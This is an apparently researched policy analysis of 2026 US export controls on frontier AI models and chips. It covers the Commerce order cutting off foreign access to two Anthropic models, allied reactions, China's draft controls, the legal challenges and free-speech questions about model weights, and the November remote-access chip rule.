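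Critics also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the US Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The timing makes the suspicion understandable, but the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about other companies too.

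### Allies had no exemption and no say

Lutnick's letter treated citizens of Britain, France and Japan the same as those of China and Russia, although the Diffusion Rule had listed all three countries as close allies. Christakis criticises the failure to consult allies or even notify them. The letter applied to Britain even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it.

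The partial reopening on 26 June favoured Americans more clearly. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French bank not on the list could not, even just to find security flaws in its own software. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber defences.

Christakis cites a former American official, quoted in The New York Times, who called it "absurd" that the United States allowed exports of some advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians on American soil from using a leading model. Nationality is a poor guide to risk, because the order covered a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

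Even members of Congress had to rely on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe the order in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 18 June 2026). A foreign government with less access to Washington could hardly have expected to know more.

### Was it a "kill switch" aimed at Europe?

Many European politicians saw the US order as a warning about depending on American technology. Philippe Latombe, the French MP whose appeal against the Data Privacy Framework is pending, called it a clear case of a "kill switch" and said it disproved the claim that Washington would never disrupt Europe's digital services. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the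 French AI company Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, but that European measures should not discriminate against partners.

The Commission had already proposed its plan to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI earlier in June, and Canada had published a similar strategy a few days before the order. The episode gave a vivid example of the concerns behind both plans.

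Christakis shares much of the anger but disagrees with the "kill switch" reading. He thinks the order was a security measure and was not aimed at Europe, though it may have been mistaken or disproportionate.

Officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and they seem to have been content when it went offline in America too. If they had wanted to keep the technology from Europeans, they would have had no reason to take it from Americans.

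He then considers the alternatives and finds no law that clearly let them shut down a model for everyone at short notice. Export law controls what foreigners receive, so an order under it applies to foreigners. The main alternative, a law on economic emergencies, would have required the president to declare an emergency over a threat largely from outside the country. That law also protects the flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to recalling a product, and the United States has no agency that can recall AI software the way medicines are recalled. On this view, the order treated foreigners differently from Americans because export law was the only tool available. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s worked similarly, restricting exports while leaving Americans free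 to use the technology at home.

Finally, Christakis points out that Americans, Europeans, Indians and Japanese all lost access to the same two models at once, while Anthropic's other models kept working.

This account of 12 June is convincing, but it fits the next stage less well. From 26 June, American institutions had Mythos 5 and European ones did not, so for a time Americans did have a carve-out. That does not show hostility to Europe, since officials may have started with organisations they knew. But it shows that a restriction with no anti-European purpose can turn into a national preference within two weeks.

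Christakis himself says that the dependence is real, because one government's decision was enough to make a leading model unavailable worldwide. For a hospital or bank deciding what to buy, that dependence matters more than the government's motive. In Bracy's article, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the sudden loss of an AI model in their emergency plans.

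Some Europeans went further and argued that the continent was better off without these models. Christakis calls this counterproductive for cyber defence, because banks and hospitals need tools that find flaws before attackers do, and giving up one of the best would leave them weaker. He also finds the reaction ironic because Europe has long argued that governments should step in when a powerful model's safeguards fail. He defends that principle, but not the secrecy or haste with which Washington applied it.

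### Rivals advertise models without American controls

Competitors quickly used the episode to promote their own models. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, promising access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call all three announcements responses to American policy.

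That is probably true of the advertising but less true of the models. Large models take a long time to develop, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before the order. The wider move towards Chinese models also began before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices can explain much of that growth. The June order gave customers another reason to switch, which a cheaper American model could not remove.

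Such a shift has precedents. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American rules on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He also says that loose controls would let technology leak to China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better choice between the two risks.

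Graylin and Rosenwasser are more certain that withholding models will fail. They argue that controls on chips pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. They also say that an order like the one in June locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own work, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. The second argument overstates the problem, since many of those staff are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

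### China drafts its own controls

Customers who turn to Chinese models may soon face export controls there too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable and lists preventing misuse among its aims.

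The draft is almost the reverse of Lutnick's letter. It would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company in Singapore could therefore keep sending prompts to a server in China, while the developer might need permission to install the same model in a Singaporean data centre. The draft is closer to the Diffusion Rule, which also dealt with moving a model rather than using it remotely.

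China would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Other open-source exports would still need a licence, though the ministry proposes a simpler procedure for getting one. A Chinese developer with a restricted model might therefore have to apply before publishing its weights, whereas under the American rule a developer could publish a new model's weights without seeking permission.

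The list is still a draft, but until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). The ministry can therefore learn about planned exports before it decides which ones to forbid.

Copies of GLM-5.2 or Qwen that governments and companies have already downloaded will keep working whatever Beijing decides. But if China adopts the draft, anyone who relies on Chinese models may need Beijing's consent to get the next version.

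## Could a court strike down controls on models and weights?

An American court could well strike down another order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, if it agreed to hear the case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export law to people who only use a model over the internet, and the law probably does not cover them. A control on sending model weights abroad would be more likely to survive, because sending a copy of the weights is much closer to an ordinary export. But Congress has shielded export controls from most lawsuits, and no judge has yet ruled on an export control that concerns an AI model.

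The Commerce Department deleted its licensing category for weights in November 2026, so the next case will most likely concern another letter to a single company.

### The two provisions behind the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown describe:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It may use interim controls, and the act gives the example of informing one person that they need a licence.
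- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the department's detailed rules, lets officials require a licence for specific exports. There must be an unacceptable risk that the goods or technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, a mismatch that Harvard Law Review finds odd.

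The government's best reply is that it could not have targeted the controls more narrowly. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so a Chinese intelligence officer could have used an account opened in Canada. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, although they know of no precedent for a licence requirement that applies regardless of country or purpose. The government's argument is fairly strong for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for. It is much weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had given it only to a few partners it knew.

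Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible. But he thinks the government could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough, which the two sides disagreed about.

Section 4817 raises a procedural problem. The act requires several agencies to identify an emerging technology together, with a period for public comment, before the department controls it. The order came only three days after the models' release. The department could point out that in November 2018 it invited comments on AI as a possible emerging technology. A court would have to decide whether such a general invitation, made years before either model existed, satisfied the comment requirement.

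It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not say what that was. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might qualify if they help someone build or use a controlled hacking tool. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never mentioned individual answers.

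Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected only the company's foreign staff, who might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if the department has the authority to control a model, it still has to show that a customer who types a prompt receives an export. But in three advisory opinions cited by Mayer Brown, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was outside export law if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions are still on its website, and the industry has relied on them.

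The rules on deemed exports support the same reading because they cover only the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Users of Fable 5 saw its answers but not its weights or code.

The department would probably reply that customers can copy a model's abilities without seeing the weights. They send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

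A Harvard Law Review piece answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be a more practical way to copy something valuable than working back from object code. But distillation takes so many prompts that the risk of it could more easily justify limits on heavy or suspicious users than a ban on everyone.

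Export law exempts software already widely available to the public, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use this exemption. If giving people access to a model releases it, as the government's theory holds, Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the whole world three days before the order. The government could answer that customers never received any software they could pass on, but that would make it harder to say what Anthropic had exported. Mythos 5 was never public, so the exemption would not apply to it.

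Members of Congress have also treated remote access as a gap in the law. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities the 2018 act covers, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would apply when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version from Senator Dave McCormick's office, states that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

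The bill is not law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, showed the bill in the Senate banking committee in June 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The government can fairly argue that a pending bill proves little about an older law, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that already exists. The bill is stronger evidence when read with the department's three opinions. If Congress passes the bill, opponents of future orders will lose their best argument.

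Judges would also be freer than before to reject the department's reading. Until 2024, they generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) considers this especially worrying for agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security" to deal with changing threats. A judge may still respect an interpretation that an agency has held consistently for years, but here the long-held interpretation is the one in the old opinions.

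### Which lawsuits will courts hear?

Americans usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision if the agency gave no reasons, ignored evidence or skipped public consultation. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review, so challengers could not take Lutnick to court merely because he gave no reasons. The exemption may also weaken the effect of *Loper Bright*, which the Supreme Court based on the Administrative Procedure Act.

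Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that a claimant can still bring two kinds of claim: that officials violated the Constitution, or that they plainly exceeded their powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

Claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers rarely succeed. In a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Dong writes that two earlier challenges to the department's authority over exports failed because the claimants could not name a specific command the department had broken. FedEx, for example, lost in 2022 after objecting that the department could punish it for unknowingly carrying banned goods.

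Someone challenging an order like Lutnick's would face the same obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act does not mention remote use of a model, which is a good reason to doubt that it gives the department power over such use. But a law can fail to grant a power without clearly prohibiting its exercise. The challenger might do better to rely on section 4817, because it expressly requires a public comment period.

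Dong's own example would support a stronger claim. President Trump imposed a 25% charge on certain advanced chips bound for China, although the act forbids fees in connection with applications for export licences. The government may call the charge an import tariff, but the claimant can at least point to an express ban in the act.

A judge who agrees to hear a case may still hesitate to overrule officials about a security threat. Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for public criticism and that there was no credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. The following month, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic's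 models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

The rulings do not directly contradict each other. Fortune (2026) describes the Washington case as narrower and based on a different rule. In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Neither case concerns export law, but the California ruling suggests that a company may do better by challenging officials' motives than by arguing that its product is safe.

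Anthropic had some evidence for such a claim against the June order. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the order, and two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

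### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated over the June order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. This probably strengthened its right to sue, because the order itself barred those developers. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the government could have blamed Anthropic for their loss of access.

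Legion filed its case, number 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It asked the judge to annul the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion made several arguments:

- The order exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.
- It also went beyond the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, as MLex report.
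- A model and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency law protects from such restrictions.
- Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

The arguments based on the emergency law had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lacks the emergency law's protection for informational materials. The argument that he exceeded his authority under the 2018 act was stronger on its merits, though Legion would have had to overcome the limits on judicial review.

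The judge never had to decide the case, because the government lifted its controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit once foreigners could use the models again. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that the case "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). She warned that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules.

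Lifting the order did not automatically end the lawsuit. American courts can continue a case after the defendant stops the disputed conduct, because otherwise a defendant could stop, have the case dismissed and start again. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back. But Legion no longer had an urgent reason to pay for a difficult case, and a plaintiff who withdraws this early can usually sue again.

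The same thing could happen next time. The order lasted eighteen days, which is hardly enough time for a judge to hear a request for a temporary block. If the department expects to lose a case, it can also end it by granting the company a licence. Developers may prefer that outcome, because they need officials' goodwill for their next model.

### Are model weights speech?

A free speech claim avoids the statutory limits on review because it rests on the Constitution. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. The best precedents come from disputes in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad or post it online.

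Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules required him to get a license first. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that these rules violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines and no proper court review. The judges limited their ruling to source code and left open whether object code was also speech.

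Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that the government can regulate code more easily than a political pamphlet, because code also makes a computer do something.

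Neither case ended with a final ruling against the controls. The California court withdrew its judgment so that more judges could rehear Bernstein's case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The Ohio professor's case went back to a lower court because of the same change. As with Legion, the government loosened a disputed rule before a court could settle whether it was lawful.

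Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about a proposed California law, adds that no human writes the weights and hardly anyone can read them. On this view, a government that restricts weights because they could help someone build a weapon is regulating their function rather than expression.

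On the opposing side, another essay in Lawfare contends that language models are models of human expression and so have a good claim to full protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech too, because otherwise the government could decide which answers a model may give. Even the essay that defends safety laws accepts that the government could not forbid AI systems to criticise it.

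Barthold's concern is serious, but it does not mean that every copy of a model's weights is speech. A court could protect the model's political answers and still let the government control the weights that produce them, especially if the controls depend on the model's hacking ability. The developer's best counterargument is that its staff deliberately shaped how the model answers, even though nobody wrote the individual weights.

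How a court classifies a control determines how much the government has to prove. If the court treated it as a restriction on the content of speech, officials would need a compelling reason and the narrowest workable rule. If it treated weights as a tool with some expressive use, an important reason and a reasonably tailored rule would probably be enough. The Supreme Court applied this easier test in January 2025 when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that free speech was at stake but accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data.

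In October 2026, Vagle argued that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The classic list of these protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that censors must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go to court themselves if they want to ban a film, and that the reviewing court must rule promptly. Later cases also require clear standards for granting a permit.

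Lutnick's order would have failed almost all of these conditions. It contained no standard for getting a licence and no deadline for a decision, and the Export Control Reform Act rules out ordinary judicial review. The AI Diffusion Rule did better because it at least published its criteria. It also exempted open-weight models, whose developers have the best free speech claims.

The government would lose some speed and secrecy by adding these protections. It might have to show a judge evidence that a model was dangerous, which it never did publicly in June. But courts could handle classified evidence, since American judges already examine secret material in other security cases. The tradeoff seems reasonable for a government that wants its controls to last.

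### What the tariff ruling means for export controls

In February 2026 the Supreme Court showed that it would reject a very broad reading of a trade law, even when the president had declared a national emergency. Trump had used the 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. The law lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs.

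Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which says the government needs clear permission from Congress before it uses an old law for something of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

An opponent of model controls could make a similar argument. Lutnick claimed a new power under wording that his department had read more narrowly for years. If "export" covers every prompt from abroad, the department can decide which foreigners may use almost any American online service. Congress would probably have mentioned so large a power if it had meant to grant it.

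The government has two good replies. First, tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas the 2018 act plainly authorises export licences, so the dispute is only about how far the licensing power extends. Second, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, has argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy. The argument from the tariff case is therefore weak against controls on sending weights abroad, though it remains strong against controls on using a model.

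In the tariff case, the Supreme Court could simply decide what the law meant. Because of the limits on review, a court hearing an export case would first have to find that the department had plainly broken a clear prohibition, and a debatable reading of "export" may not meet that standard.

A defeat in court does not always end a policy. On the day he lost, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law. The department could likewise replace a defective order with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests using the department's temporary category for newly controlled technology, which would at least let all developers know which technical features cause concern.

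### What an ally would lose

Suppose Japan and the United States agree to keep the weights of their strongest models away from certain countries, and an American court then strikes down the US rule implementing the agreement. Until the department or Congress wrote a new rule, American developers could sell weights to customers whom Japanese companies had to refuse. If Japan had accepted costly security standards in return for an exemption from American licences, the exemption would be worth nothing, because nobody would need a licence.

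Japan had a similar experience with tariffs. In 2025 it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a deal that lowered U.S. tariffs on Japanese goods. Some of those tariffs rested on the emergency law, so Japan had made concessions partly to escape tariffs that the president had no power to impose.

But some American defeats in court would help allies. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 in June would have been glad to see a judge block the order. The effect depends on the reason for the ruling:

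| What the court decides | Which controls survive | Effect on an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of a model is not an export | Controls on sending weights abroad | Washington loses one way of cutting off its hospitals and banks, but also a way of excluding hostile users |
| A rule against military intelligence cannot support a worldwide ban | Orders aimed at particular countries and users | Mostly a gain, because ordinary allied users were never the stated target |
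| Weights are speech and the licensing procedure is unfair | None under that procedure, until the government adds safeguards | The ally loses a control it may have relied on, perhaps for months or years |
| Officials acted to punish one company | The underlying export laws | Its users regain that company's models, but another order remains possible |

Allies would have little influence over any of these cases. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, so the free speech claim belongs to American developers and users. Allied governments could file a brief explaining their interests, but they would depend on someone else to sue and keep the case going.

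A victory might also cover fewer people than the challengers hope. In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a federal policy for everyone when an order protecting only the claimants would be enough. If Legion had won a temporary block, the judge might have restored access only for Legion's developers. Other users would then have had to wait for Anthropic or the government to act, or bring their own cases.

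The consequences of a ruling against a weights control would be harder to repair than those of the tariff decision, because nobody can recall weights that developers send abroad while a control is suspended. Tariffs can be repaid, though slowly. In June 2026 American customs officials were still building the system for repaying importers, and the government was contesting some of the refunds on appeal (Husch Blackwell, 2026).

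## How secure is a country's access to foreign computing power?

A country's access to foreign computing power lasts only as long as the government that controls the chips allows it. The US government usually controls access to the most advanced chips. In November 2026, it imposed new licence requirements on five countries with three days' warning. It has promised other countries generous access, but mostly in documents that no court could enforce.

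### How compute crosses borders

A country can import chips for its own data centres, or its companies can rent chips that stay abroad. American law continues to apply to imported chips after the sale, so importing is less secure than it looks, even though a foreign government cannot simply switch off machines in another country's data centres.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan to make most of its chips. US export law still covers them because it extends to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A Malaysian company that owns such chips may need an American licence to send them to Thailand (a "re-export") or to give them a new user or purpose within Malaysia (an "in-country transfer").

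US Commerce Department opinions from 2009 and 2014 long kept rented computing capacity outside US export law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap by controlling chip exports instead of rentals. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson,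 2026). The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so the rule also applies when the customer is the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is low for an AI data centre. The measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of chips. An operator cannot easily stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share resources, as Morrison Foerster points out.

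The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, could presumably still rent thousands of chips to choose which videos people see, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot. The data centre therefore has to find out what its customers are computing.

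An operator that takes on such customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Operators that already served them when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", which mainly threatens their next chip purchases. Officials will judge applications case by case. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves the bureau only four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline.

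The second part of the rule applies to whole countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, even if no Chinese company will use them, because the bureau thinks too many chips leave these countries illegally. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

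Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this second requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. But the exemption does not cover the first requirement, so the American company still needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

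The bureau also threatens governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it lists possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

The rule's opening summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion, so a government cannot easily tell how much enforcement would satisfy the United States. The first threat would probably need a legal basis other than the Export Control Reform Act, which is about exports. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 has removed one of the easier options.

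The rule calls the chips it controls "SI semiconductors" and never uses the term "artificial intelligence" for them. It follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced that term with "Super Intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The name is new, but the chips are the same as before. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a future AI far more capable than people, so a foreign reader could easily mistake the rule for a narrow control on systems that do not exist yet.

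### Is the rule easier to defend than the Anthropic order?

The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order to Anthropic, which treated using a model as an export. The new rule regulates shipments of physical chips, which export law plainly covers. The department can also say that it has long asked exporters how their goods will be used.

The government's legal case for requiring licences is weakest for chips that are already abroad. An operator that swaps a Malaysian customer for a Chinese one may need a licence even though it does not send or sell a chip to anyone. The government answers that its regulations count a change of use within a country as a transfer. That argument is good if "use" means the purpose of the computing. It is weaker if the chips do the same work as before and only the customer's nationality has changed, though the government could then argue that the customer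 is the new user.

The rule could also be challenged over who wrote it, though this would probably fail. The 2018 act gives the Commerce Secretary the main role in running export controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had drafted the text and ordered its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen this happen before. However, Commerce issued the rule in its own name, and the act expects it to consult other departments.

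The department also skipped the usual public consultation. Johnson explains that an "interim final" rule takes effect before the government considers any comments, and that the department cited the 2018 act as its authority for this. A country that depends on American chips could thus lose licence-free access without having had a chance to object.

### What Washington has promised its partners

While it restricted some countries, the United States also made deals that offered others more compute or closer cooperation.

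| Arrangement | What it offers | Legal form | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips without licences for the government and approved companies | Political framework of May 2025, then a US export rule of July 2026 | Chips still flow, but large sales of compute to Chinese companies now need a licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Access to American AI systems and chips | Memorandum of November 2025, with individual US approvals | Saudi companies probably still need licences |
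| US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal | Cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy | Non-binding memorandum of September 2025 | The United States suspended work on it in December 2025 |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | Non-binding declaration of December 2025 | More countries joined, but Singapore, an early signatory, now needs licences |

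The Emirates have the best terms. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a campus of data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts. As of October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). G42, the Emirati company in charge, wants to sell AI services from the campus to customers abroad.

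At first the project depended on individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. On 10 July 2026 it removed the licence requirement on AI chips and servers for G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the Emirates, as Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

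This is more secure than a memorandum, because customs officers and exporters can rely on a published regulation and the bureau has to change the text to take the access away. But the bureau can make that change by itself, as it did to five other countries four months later. Some of the official reasons for the July rule could also disappear. Freifeld writes that the department praised the Emirates' help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as well as their investments in the United States, which it put at more than $1 trillion. Chip access granted partly as a reward for good relations is unlikely to last if those relations turn bad.

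The terms also tie access closely to corporate nationality. G42 can buy the most advanced chips without limit but must become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). If that period began when the rule was published in July, it ends around April 2027. The Emirates would then host one of the world's largest computing centres, but a company under closer American control would run it.

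Mattone adds that critics feared G42 would rent its compute to Beijing. The November rule partly addresses this concern because it applies to data centres in both Abu Dhabi and Malaysia. Washington can therefore influence both which chips the Emirates buy and which customers they sell to.

American domestic politics could upset the arrangement too. In the July rule, the administration promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a business linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and wanted Lutnick to testify about it. A future administration that shared her view could undo the July rule as easily as this one scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule.

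Saudi Arabia's access is less secure. Its memorandum, which the White House announced during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit in November 2025, made only a general promise of access to leading American systems. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, and Saudi Arabia has long belonged to one of them. Both Gulf states also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Its chief executive resigned in November 2026 after a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. Hancock (2026) says in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the turmoil could complicate both states' plans.

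The British memorandum shows how a technology deal can stall over an unrelated dispute. It creates no legal obligations, and the two governments tied its start to progress on a wider trade deal. When the United States suspended work on it, American officials were reportedly unhappy about Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain lost little compute, because its companies could already buy American chips and the promised private investments did not legally depend on the memorandum. But Britain had no way to make the United States continue cooperating.

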